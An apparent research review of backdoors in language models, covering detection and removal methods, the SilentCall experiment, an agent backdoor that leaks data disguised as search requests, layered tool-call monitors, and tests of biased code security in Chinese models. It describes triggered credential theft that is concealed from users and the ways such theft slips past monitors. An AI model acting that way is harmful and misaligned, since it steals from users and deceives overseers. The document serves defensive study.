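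The base model still needs its own test, even though only the fine-tuned version will run. Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor enough to make it harder to find without making it safe. The plain backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents always worked at release but usually failed after fine-tuning, so a tester who tried the right trigger once would almost certainly have caught it before fine-tuning and probably missed it afterwards. Fine-tuning may also overwrite the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner searches for. A developer who finds a problem in the base model can also reject the model before paying to fine-tune it.

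Clean scans of both a base model and its descendant are better evidence than a clean scan of one, but their error rates don't multiply. If a scanner misses 12% of backdoors, two independent scans would both miss about 1.5%. These scans are not independent, because a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't recognise will probably get past it both times. A second scan adds more evidence if it uses a different method.

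Comparing the two models can't replace testing each of them. Suppose that the base model's weights are *C* + *B*, where *B* is the change that planted a backdoor, and that fine-tuning adds *F*. Then

(*C* + *B* + *F*) − (*C* + *B*) = *F*,

and the backdoor has dropped out. The same happens with behaviour: if both models respond to the trigger in the same way, a comparison of their answers shows no difference. A comparison can reveal what fine-tuning changed, including advertisements that FAB has just activated, but not a flaw that both models share.

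This also limits the activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues. If the anchor descends from the same backdoored base as the suspect, it has the same hidden behaviour, and the trigger produces little or no difference between them. An anchor from an unrelated developer usually avoids the problem, but it could still fail if someone planted the backdoor in public web text that both developers trained on.

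## Removing backdoors and limiting what a backdoored model can reach

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor in a base model can reject the model, try to remove any backdoor, or use the model only where a backdoor could do little harm. Rejecting the model is simplest, but its replacement may be just as hard to check. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, so researchers have designed other methods specifically to do so. The methods below don't require knowing the trigger, but the more effective ones require either knowing what the backdoor does or having a clean version of the model.

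### Pruning

Pruning deletes or weakens parts of a network. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried Fine-Pruning, which removes units that rarely activate, on backdoored text classifiers built from Llama 2 and still measured attack success rates of 14% to 54%. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) set the smallest half of an adapter's weights to zero in a backdoored Llama 3.1 model, which still complied with 71% to 92% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

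A more selective method called DeCNIP comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It first searches for a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, *a*<sub>trig</sub>, to its average on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, *a*<sub>norm</sub>. It selects a neuron if both activations are positive and

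*a*<sub>trig</sub> − *a*<sub>norm</sub> > *η* and (*a*<sub>trig</sub> − *a*<sub>norm</sub>) / *a*<sub>norm</sub> > *λ*,

where *η* and *λ* are fixed thresholds. In some layers it also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by a large enough amount. Finally, it multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a factor below 1, which weakens them, or by 0, which deletes them.

Li and colleagues tested DeCNIP on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report that it cut the attack success rate by more than 95%, so a backdoor that worked 60% of the time would work less than 3% of the time afterwards. DeCNIP changed 0.1% of neurons and preserved 97% of benchmark performance on average.

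DeCNIP adapts its search from GCG, a technique for finding strings that make even clean models answer harmful requests, so it may find a general weakness instead of the planted trigger. In a small test on one Llama model, Iwahana and colleagues found that a GCG string and a planted trigger changed the model's activations in less similar ways than two planted triggers did, even when the answers were nearly the same. DeCNIP's reported results suggest that it often weakens the right neurons anyway. But it searches only for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, so it offers little protection against one that steals data.

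### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the model's internal activations rather than for harmful prompts. Defenders don't need to guess the trigger's words, because many different triggers may change the activations in similar ways.

A method called BEEAR alternates between two steps. It finds a change *δ* to the activations at one layer that makes the model begin a harmful answer, and then adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model refuses despite the change. In symbols, it minimises

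*L*<sub>safe</sub>(*θ*, *δ*\*), where *δ*\* = argmin<sub>*δ*</sub> *L*<sub>harm</sub>(*θ*, *δ*).

*L*<sub>harm</sub> is low when the model starts to comply, and *L*<sub>safe</sub> is low when it refuses. The defender does not need a clean model but must know which behaviour to search for.

Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It reduced the success rate of a random-string trigger from 84% to 8%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness scored out of 10, fell from 5.30 to 1.59. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the attack still worked 59% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the model lost much less ability, but triggers that had several parts or depended on meaning still worked 30% of the time on average after BEEAR. Both teams were comparing BEEAR with their own methods, and BEEAR might do better with more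 careful tuning.

### Merging with a clean model

Chen and colleagues propose Lethe, a method that dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. They designed it for a customer who sends a trusted pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the returned model. The customer uses LoRA to fine-tune another copy of the original on about 10% of the training data, then merges it with the returned model.

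A simple weighted average shows how this works. Let *W*<sub>0</sub> be the original weights, *F* the useful change that the outside company made, *B* the change that planted the backdoor, and *C* the customer's own clean fine-tuning. If the clean model has weight *t* in the average, the result is

*t*(*W*<sub>0</sub> + *C*) + (1 − *t*)(*W*<sub>0</sub> + *F* + *B*) = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *tC* + (1 − *t*)(*F* + *B*).

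When *t* is one half, the merge halves *B*. Attack success can fall by much more than half, because a trigger that no longer outweighs the rest of the input fails completely. The merge also halves *F*, but *C* improves performance on the same task and makes up for much of the loss. By default, Lethe merges along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This contributes much less than merging. In a Llama 2 emotion classifier with a backdoor that always worked, definitions alone reduced the attack's success rate to 98%, merging alone reduced it to 13%, and both together reduced it to 3%.

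Across five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Lethe reduced the success rate of every attack on text classification to below 7%. For chat models, the rate fell to between 0% and 16%. A backdoor that inserted a chosen line into computer code had worked 10% to 43% of the time, and Lethe reduced that to at most 4%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually dropped by less than three percentage points, though in one DeepSeek chat test it dropped from 93% to 79%. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipated the merge and subtracted a clean model's weights in advance. Those attacks still succeeded 9% to 15% of the time.

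These results don't carry over to an untrusted base model. If the backdoor is already in the original weights, the customer's supposedly clean copy inherits it, and the merge gives

*t*(*W*<sub>0</sub> + *B* + *C*) + (1 − *t*)(*W*<sub>0</sub> + *B* + *F*) = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *B* + *tC* + (1 − *t*)*F*.

The backdoor remains at full strength. A model from an unrelated developer can't replace the clean copy, because averaging makes sense only for models whose weights correspond. Lethe is most useful when a developer trusts the original release and wants to keep what a less trusted party added to it.

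### Planting and removing a known backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues propose a method that needs no clean model. They began by measuring how a trigger *t* changes a model's activations *h* at each layer:

TAC(*t*) = mean over prompts *x* of [*h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*)].

Researchers planted pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. When one trigger was a string and the other was a writing style, the changes still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

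If backdoors share an internal mechanism, damaging one should damage others. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor by training the model to give harmful answers after a trigger of the defender's choosing. The training also includes refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model doesn't become generally unsafe. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when the dummy trigger is present. In the main experiments, each stage used 200 examples with the dummy trigger.

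The team tested received models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three types of unknown trigger. Attack success fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training the Llama model on refusals without first planting a dummy left attack success at 24–88%, so the dummy appears to help. The method also substantially reduced attack success in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

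The loss of ability varied with the model and the dummy trigger. MT-Bench scores barely changed for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points from about 4.6. Using a Bible-style dummy trigger instead of an inserted word lowered Qwen's score by more than 0.8 points in two of three tests.

The main limitation is that the dummy must have the same purpose as the unknown backdoor. A dummy that made the model insult the user barely weakened a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, which would take more resources and might reduce the model's ability further. They planted all their unknown backdoors through fine-tuning and did not test an attacker who designed a backdoor to avoid the shared mechanism.

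| Method | Models | Attack success after removal | Cost in ability | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the smallest adapter weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71% to 92% | Little change | The weights |
| DeCNIP | Six models, 7 to 70 billion | Less than 5% of the starting rate | 3% of benchmark performance on average | The backdoor's purpose |
| BEEAR, as tested by Iwahana and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8% to 59% | 0.5 to 3.7 points out of 10 | The backdoor's purpose |
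| Lethe | Five models, 1.5 to 7 billion | Under 7% in classification; 0% to 16% in chat | Usually under 3 percentage points | A trusted original model and clean task data |
| Dummy backdoor | Three models, 7 to 8 billion, in the main tests | 0% to 7% | None to 0.6 points out of 10 in the main tests | The backdoor's purpose |

Researchers could measure these success rates because they had the triggers, but a developer without the trigger can't tell whether removal has worked. Showing that a dummy trigger no longer works doesn't prove that the original backdoor is gone. Further training can also undo a repair, as Jin and colleagues found with several defences for image encoders. A developer should therefore attempt removal after the last round of fine-tuning and still treat the model as possibly backdoored.

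### SilentCall

A backdoor that survives removal is more dangerous in a model that can use tools. A model's text output does harm only when a person or a program acts on it, but a tool call can copy a file or send a message before anyone reads the model's answer.

The *SilentCall* experiment shows how easily a model's publisher could exploit this. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant runs commands to carry out software tasks, and made two training examples from each. The clean example gave the current year as earlier than 2026, while the poisoned one gave it as 2026 and added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. The examples were otherwise identical, including the final reply, which never mentioned the extra command.

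Because the date is the only clue to whether the extra command belongs, this pairing teaches the model to treat it as the trigger for stealing. The unchanged reply teaches the model to conceal the theft by reporting only the legitimate work. When the researchers showed the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the theft did not make the attack more reliable.

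The researchers used versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both models stole the credentials almost every time when the date was in 2026. In 95% to 97% of thefts, the model also issued the command the user's task required, so someone approving commands would see the upload alongside a legitimate command. The researchers expect many users to stop checking and switch to automatic approval after a long run of correct results.

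Of 161 training runs on the smaller model, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, but reliable backdoors became common at about 1,000. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the model often stole credentials even without the trigger, which would make it easier to catch.

### A layered check on tool calls

*SilentCall* proposes checking every tool call before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million parameters first labels the call safe, warning or critical, in about 4 milliseconds. Critical calls go to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call.

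On 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every theft but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge still caught every theft and reduced false alarms to 1.73%, or about 17 wrongly blocked calls per 1,000 legitimate ones. The average delay was about half a second per call. It would probably be shorter in normal use, because about a third of the test calls were malicious and all of those went to the judge. A smaller judge missed two thefts that the classifier had flagged, so adding a weak judge can make detection worse.

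The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the classifier would catch other attacks. Every malicious call in the test used the same command, and the destination's name included "exfil", a common abbreviation for data theft. That command wasn't in the classifier's training data, which is encouraging, but a real attacker would choose a less suspicious name.

The study's other two successful detectors inspect the model itself. At a sampling temperature of 2, the backdoored models issued the planted command on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, while clean models never did in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. The largest shift in the weights was also 1.5 to 2.2 times as large in the backdoored models as in clean models trained by the same recipe. A model-sharing platform might be able to reproduce the recipe for that comparison, but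 few downstream developers could.

### Theft disguised as a search

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built a backdoor that would be harder for such a check to catch. When a user asks about certain subjects, the agent reads what it has stored about that user and sends it to the attacker inside what looks like a search request. A judge that checks whether the user's question justifies a search would often approve the request. In three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the backdoor activated on more than 94% of the questions meant to trigger it, and MT-Bench scores fell by less than 1%.

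The attacker's server can also return text that encourages the agent to ask the user for more information. Zhang and Pei estimate that five turns could reveal about 8 of 10 personal details if the user always cooperated, but fewer than 3 if each turn had only a 50% chance of continuing the conversation usefully. They calculated these figures from separate test results instead of measuring them with real users.

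Two common security filters did not prevent the theft because they examined the text coming into the agent, not the data it sent out. Zhang and Pei recommend limiting outbound requests to approved destinations and checking what each request contains. They would also separate the tools that read private memory from those that use the network, so that an agent would need explicit permission to use both in one task. The study did not test these measures.

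### The same backdoored model in three jobs

Suppose an insurer unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and uses three copies of it. One sorts claims into "pay" and "investigate", and a trigger phrase makes it return the label the attacker chose. Another suggests code that an engineer reviews, and the trigger makes it add a security flaw. The third is an agent with company credentials and internet access, and the trigger makes it send out those credentials.

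Three protections are available. Least privilege means giving software only the access its task requires. An outbound allow-list blocks network traffic except to approved destinations. Independent validation checks the result by a method that doesn't rely on the suspect model.

| Damage | Least privilege | Outbound allow-list | Independent validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier approves a fraudulent claim | No protection | No protection | Works on claims that someone rechecks |
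| The assistant adds plainly malicious code | Limits what the code can reach | Can stop the code from contacting the attacker | Usually catches it |
| The assistant adds a subtle security flaw | Limits what an intruder can reach | May stop an intruder from sending data out | May miss it |
| The agent sends out credentials | Limits what the credentials can open | Stops it unless an approved destination can pass on the data | Works if the check comes before the call |
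| The agent misuses access that it needs | No protection | No protection | Works if the check comes before the action |
| Any copy gives a subtly wrong answer | No protection | No protection | Works only if someone can establish the right answer |

The claims classifier needs no tools, credentials or network connection. If the surrounding program accepts only the two labels, a backdoor can't make the classifier steal files. But the program would still accept a wrong "pay" label, so a fraudster who puts the trigger in a claim may get the money. Randomly auditing 5% of approved claims would catch a single fraud only 5% of the time. If the fraudster made 20 such claims, the chance of auditing at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. Requiring a person to approve large payments would limit the loss from each fraud.

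The coding assistant can't send anything out if it has no network access, but the code it writes may later run on a machine that is connected. The insurer therefore also has to restrict the machines that test and run the code. A reviewer would probably notice a command that uploads passwords, but a missing permission check looks like an ordinary mistake, and tests find it only if someone thought to test for it. The insurer should not rely on the same model to write those tests or review the code, because the trigger could affect that work too.

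The agent can do damage immediately, and its reply may not mention what it did. An allow-list would stop an upload to an unknown address. If the insurer keeps files on a cloud storage service, the list should approve only the insurer's own storage there, because approving the whole service would let an attacker with an account on it receive the data. The insurer can also keep credentials in a separate program that adds them to approved requests, so that the model never has access to them. An agent allowed to change customer records can still change them wrongly, so it should need independent approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

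Even with the network blocked, a model can leak its fine-tuning data in its answers, and an employee can act on a bad answer. The agent might misstate one exclusion in a long insurance policy without making any unusual tool call that a monitor could detect. Independent validation works well when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as when a program recalculates a total or an employee compares a quotation with its source. It works poorly for judgements that would take an expert as long to check as to make, so an insurer should not rely on a model it can't clear for those, even if the model has no tools.

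## Tests of whether Chinese models write less secure code for some users

Three companies have tested whether released Chinese models write less secure code for some customers than for others, by asking for similar programs many times and changing the description of the customer. Each found at least one model that did, but none has shown that a developer planted the behaviour. Each company sells security or AI services that such findings help to promote.

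### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers used the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as web development and cryptography. In the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), they told the model who the code was for, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. They used 121 versions of this prompt, including one that named no customer, and ran each version with every task five times. This produced 30,250 responses per model, or 250 per version. A second language model rated how vulnerable the code was.

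R1's responses contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer and 27.2% of the time when the code was for a control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, but doesn't give the rates. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after writing a detailed plan in its reasoning.

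In a follow-up, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community but left out authentication, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request an unspecified number of times and found severe flaws each time. The flaws were milder when the site was for a football fan club.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected its code. A policy brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, is nevertheless titled *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The brief claims that R1 added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike's report describes that pattern only for refusals.

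### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model in May 2026. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials. The tests mainly compared prompts that named no customer with prompts that said the code was for a US federal agency. The refusal rates in the table come from separate requests for politically sensitive government software, such as a tool for Chinese whistleblowers to contact the FBI.

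| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals of politically sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, US) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American model's. A buyer who excluded Chinese models would therefore have excluded the one that did best. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

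Booz Allen writes that "we do not have proof at this point that code flaws are intentionally introduced", and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. But the word "obfuscated" in the headline of its press release, *First head-to-head analysis finds Chinese LLMs produced and obfuscated vulnerable code* (2026), suggests that the models hid the flaws. The evidence Booz Allen describes is that standard scanners missed them, which also happens with flaws that nobody has tried to hide.

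The company recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure use. In the same document, it promotes its own ability to evaluate foreign models, a service that Help Net Security confirms it sells. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the tests, though it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong.

The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* shows larger problems. It counts 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. The appendix attributes the missing 70% to refusals, but the average refusal rate in the table is about 35%, even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals. The appendix also claims that every Chinese model always refused the China-related tasks, which contradicts DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%.

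Booz Allen also ran prompts for a Chinese government agency and for harmless customers such as a local restaurant, but it has not published those vulnerability scores, which matter most for interpreting the 130%. If Qwen3-Coder's code was just as insecure for the Chinese agency, the model wasn't singling out Americans.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, an Israeli startup, published the comparison between US and Chinese users that Booz Allen left out. According to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news account, 70% of the applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote for a US defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59% of those for a Chinese customer. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It’s for US*, reports the same gap as a relative difference of 19%.

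The Russian account doesn't mention a test with no customer named, so the model may have written worse code than usual for the American customer or better code than usual for the Chinese one. It also doesn't identify the Chinese customer as a defence contractor. If the Chinese customer was in another industry, the difference could come from the industry rather than the country.

The gap disappeared after Hirundo, which sells this kind of change, altered the model's parameters. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that the company edits weights to remove political bias and was preparing to release a "Westernized" Qwen. Hirundo therefore benefits commercially both from finding the gap and from removing it.

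### Chance differences

With 121 versions of a prompt, some will produce worse code by luck. Suppose that CrowdStrike's 19% and 27.2% each come from 250 independent responses. The gap divided by its standard error is

*z* = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike could compare 120 prompts with the baseline, so it should expect three or four such gaps even if the customer made no difference. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence taken alone.

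CrowdStrike's wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the harmful prompts it names concern groups and places that Beijing treats as sensitive. Its data could probably show whether chance explains the pattern. The 121 prompt versions appear to combine 12 kinds of organisation with nine places or groups (each list including "none") and to add 13 named organisations. If so, about 3,000 responses per model mention Tibet, and their average would be much more reliable than a figure from one version's 250 responses.

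Scoring errors are a separate problem. CrowdStrike's judge model correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of 85 responses that a person also rated, so its error rate was about as large as the gap it was measuring. Random errors would make a real gap look smaller. But comments in the code often identify the customer, and a judge that was more likely to rate code as vulnerable when it was for a Tibetan bank could create a gap where none existed. CrowdStrike doesn't mention hiding the customer's identity from the judge.

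Booz Allen did not publish margins of error or the number of scored runs for each comparison. Its 1,016 scored runs average about 200 per model, spread over as many as 27 customer descriptions and several tasks. Three of the four Chinese models had higher scores for the US agency, but if each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least three would rise 31% of the time. The size of Qwen3-Coder's increase is better evidence than the number of models whose scores rose.

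Hirundo's result is in the same direction for the same model, so chance is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-Coder than for the others. The strength of this added evidence depends on the sample size, which the Russian account doesn't give. A gap of 11 points would occur by chance about one time in ten with 100 applications per customer, but less than once in 3,000 with 500.

### Unusual context

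Language models often change their code in response to details that shouldn't matter. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested this by varying the user's demographic description in prompts to GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model. A scanner flagged 48 security issues with no description, and between 34 and 71 with one. The highest count is 48% above the count with no description, a larger relative rise than CrowdStrike's Tibet figure, but the study found no systematic pattern by persona. Counts near 50 typically vary by about seven by chance, so much of this range may be noise. Nearly all the issues were also minor, while CrowdStrike was concerned with severe ones.

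*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that a prompt's wording can change how vulnerable the resulting code is, and that the size of the effect depends on the model and the programming language. Claude's 18% improvement in the Booz Allen test shows that an American model can respond to the words "federal agency" too. One possible but untested explanation is that Claude wrote more careful code because the prompt implied a government customer, while Qwen3-Coder made more mistakes because it attempted a more elaborate program.

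Differences between models are also larger than most of these customer effects. Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training, measured between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code across more than 30 models, a 15-fold range. In an October 2026 test by Veracode, a code-scanning company, even the two best models failed 27% of security tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. A customer's code would therefore need security testing whichever model wrote it.

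### Political training and deliberate sabotage

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation draws on *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. This explanation requires the reverse effect, in which political training leads to insecure code. That is plausible, but the original experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

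A more ordinary mechanism may be that training that makes a model reluctant to help also makes its help worse, as an example from Booz Allen suggests. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the program anyway, with six references to software packages that didn't exist. The rule was about warfare in general and wasn't specific to Chinese politics. CrowdStrike's results for the Islamic State also fit this explanation. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists the Islamic State among the groups for which DeepSeek wrote more flawed code, and developers in most countries would train a model to be wary of it.

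Political training explains DeepSeek's behaviour towards Tibet and Falun Gong better than it explains Qwen3-Coder's behaviour towards a US agency, which is not a forbidden subject in China. In Booz Allen's table, the two models that refused most often also had the largest increases in vulnerabilities, which fits this explanation, but four Chinese models are too few to establish a relationship. Hirundo's edit also offers some support, because if removing political bias also removed the security gap, the two may share a cause. To show that, Hirundo would need to make an equally large edit unrelated to politics and find that the gap remained.

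Deliberate sabotage would probably look different from R1's behaviour. The sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities when triggered, while R1's rate rose by less than 50%. Some of R1's flawed code for a Tibetan bank was not even valid PHP, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. These observations make sabotage less likely but don't rule it out, because a careful saboteur might choose a weak effect that is easy to deny. Reports of other suspicious behaviour are also ambiguous. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* describes a rare upload attempt that Cohere, a competitor of Alibaba, could not classify as deliberate or accidental.

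### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would match customers by industry and change only the country. Identically worded prompts could request code for a defence contractor, a tax office or a restaurant in the United States, China, India, Brazil or an invented country. Other prompts would name groups that the Chinese government opposes and groups that most governments oppose. Researchers would give every prompt to several Chinese and American models.

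Let *v*(*m*, *c*) be the share of programs with a serious vulnerability when models from country *m* write for customers in country *c*. The main measurement would be

*D* = [*v*(China, US) − *v*(China, China)] − [*v*(US, US) − *v*(US, China)].

The first bracket measures how much worse Chinese models do for American customers than for Chinese ones. The second measures the same gap for American models. Subtracting the second from the first removes any effect that the customer's description has on models in general, such as a tendency to write more complicated programs for American government work.

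Researchers would need about 410 independent responses for each customer description to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in insecure code from 19% to 27.2% of responses. If they planned 100 comparisons and corrected for making that many, they would need about 980. Using many different tasks would be better than repeating a few, because repetition shows only how the model handles those few. Researchers should also choose the main comparisons in advance and publish the results of all of them.

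The people and programs scoring the code should not be given the identity of the model or the customer, so testers would first have to remove customers' names from the code and its comments. The scorers should try to exploit flaws as well as scan for them. They should also separately record refusals and code that doesn't run, because otherwise a model that refuses the hardest tasks could appear to write safer code.

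| Explanation | Expected result in Chinese models | Expected result in American models |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Exploitable flaws concentrated on valuable foreign targets, with little loss of quality elsewhere | No matching gap |
| Side effect of political or safety training | More bugs of every kind for subjects the model is trained to avoid | A similar effect for subjects their own developers restrict |
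| Sensitivity to unusual context | Results that change with wording, including for invented countries | Similar changes |
| Chance | Gaps that disappear with new samples | The same |

The researchers should also test each model at several stages of training. They could give a raw pretrained model the start of a program file, with an opening comment that names the customer, and let the model complete it. A gap in code security between customers at that stage would point to the pretraining data, which might have been poisoned or might have caused the gap by accident, while a gap that appeared only in the instruction-tuned release would point to later training. Investigators could not prove the developer's intent from the outputs alone and would need training records or testimony from staff.

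The most useful test for a downstream developer would compare models before and after fine-tuning on the same clean coding data. In one relevant test, CrowdStrike found that a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers often had more extreme biases than R1. CrowdStrike published no matching result for the original Llama, so this doesn't prove that R1's answers transferred the bias. But it suggests that developers should test for such biases when they fine-tune an American base model on a Chinese model's output, as well as when they start from Chinese weights.

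## How likely a reputable developer is to plant a backdoor

The coding tests of Chinese models can't establish intent, and screening can't show that a large model is free of backdoors, so a buyer judging the risk of sabotage has to consider who would have a reason to attempt it and what happened in comparable cases. The risk considered here is that an established developer, or someone acting through it, would deliberately put a harmful hidden behaviour into widely used weights that the developer publishes under its own name. That someone could be an intelligence service that gives the company orders, a disloyal employee, or an intruder who alters the weights before release. This risk is separate from accidental flaws, open censorship, altered copies from other accounts, and the harmless triggers that some developers plant for research, as in the Gaperon models, or to recognise their own models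 later.

### The public record

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a reputable developer planting a backdoor in a model. The Canadian AI company Cohere described the closest incident in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026. Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote that it would use no tools, then took an inventory of the machine and tried to upload a small test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million actions a week could still produce up to 100 attempts a week.

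The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that Cohere offered two explanations for the attempted upload, a habit left over from training and a deliberate "call home" mechanism. Cohere said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could tell which was right. Outside researchers mostly favoured the first. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* explains that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments. If those routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model would have learned to save files there. A researcher who read the records Cohere released found that the model could invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence of a planted backdoor.

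The habit is the better explanation, because a spy would have little reason to send placeholder text to a server that anyone can trace to Alibaba. But a test upload could also be the first step of a real theft, and the published evidence doesn't rule that out.

The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring, because investigators are not good at finding backdoors. Suppose that three widely used models contained one, and that investigators had a 90% chance of finding and proving each. The chance that they would have proved none is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1%. If they had only a 10% chance with each, it is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 73%. The second figure is probably more realistic. The lack of confirmed cases is much better evidence against backdoors that activate often than against one that activates twice a year on a particular ministry's computers, because millions of people run these models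 and some of them keep logs.

### What a developer and its government would risk

A developer can remove a backdoor from an online service after using it, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Anyone can keep a copy and test it years later with better methods, and if investigators find a trigger in a victim's logs, they can try it on the original file. The developer could still blame contaminated training data. That would easily explain a slight tendency to write insecure code for certain customers, though a backdoor that unreliable wouldn't be much use to a spy. It would be very hard to explain a more useful backdoor that way, such as one that makes the model upload passwords whenever a particular meaningless string appears in its input.

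Discovery of a backdoor would also hurt the developer's business. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor has told Congress that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", even though no one has proved that they contain a backdoor. Cursor may have other reasons, since SpaceX also develops the competing Grok models. If a backdoor were proved, the developer would lose far more customers, and other Chinese developers would probably lose some too.

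The threat of commercial loss may deter a subsidised company less than an unsubsidised one. According to a joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026), leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Such a company might worry more about displeasing its government than about losing customers.

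But the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep the models trusted. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July 2026 while insisting on security and control. That same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation that will spread Chinese AI abroad, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The two House committees argue that Beijing wants lasting foreign dependence on Chinese models. If they are right, that is a reason to expect fewer backdoors, because a discovered backdoor would drive customers away, and a government can exploit their dependence openly by changing licences or restricting access to new models.

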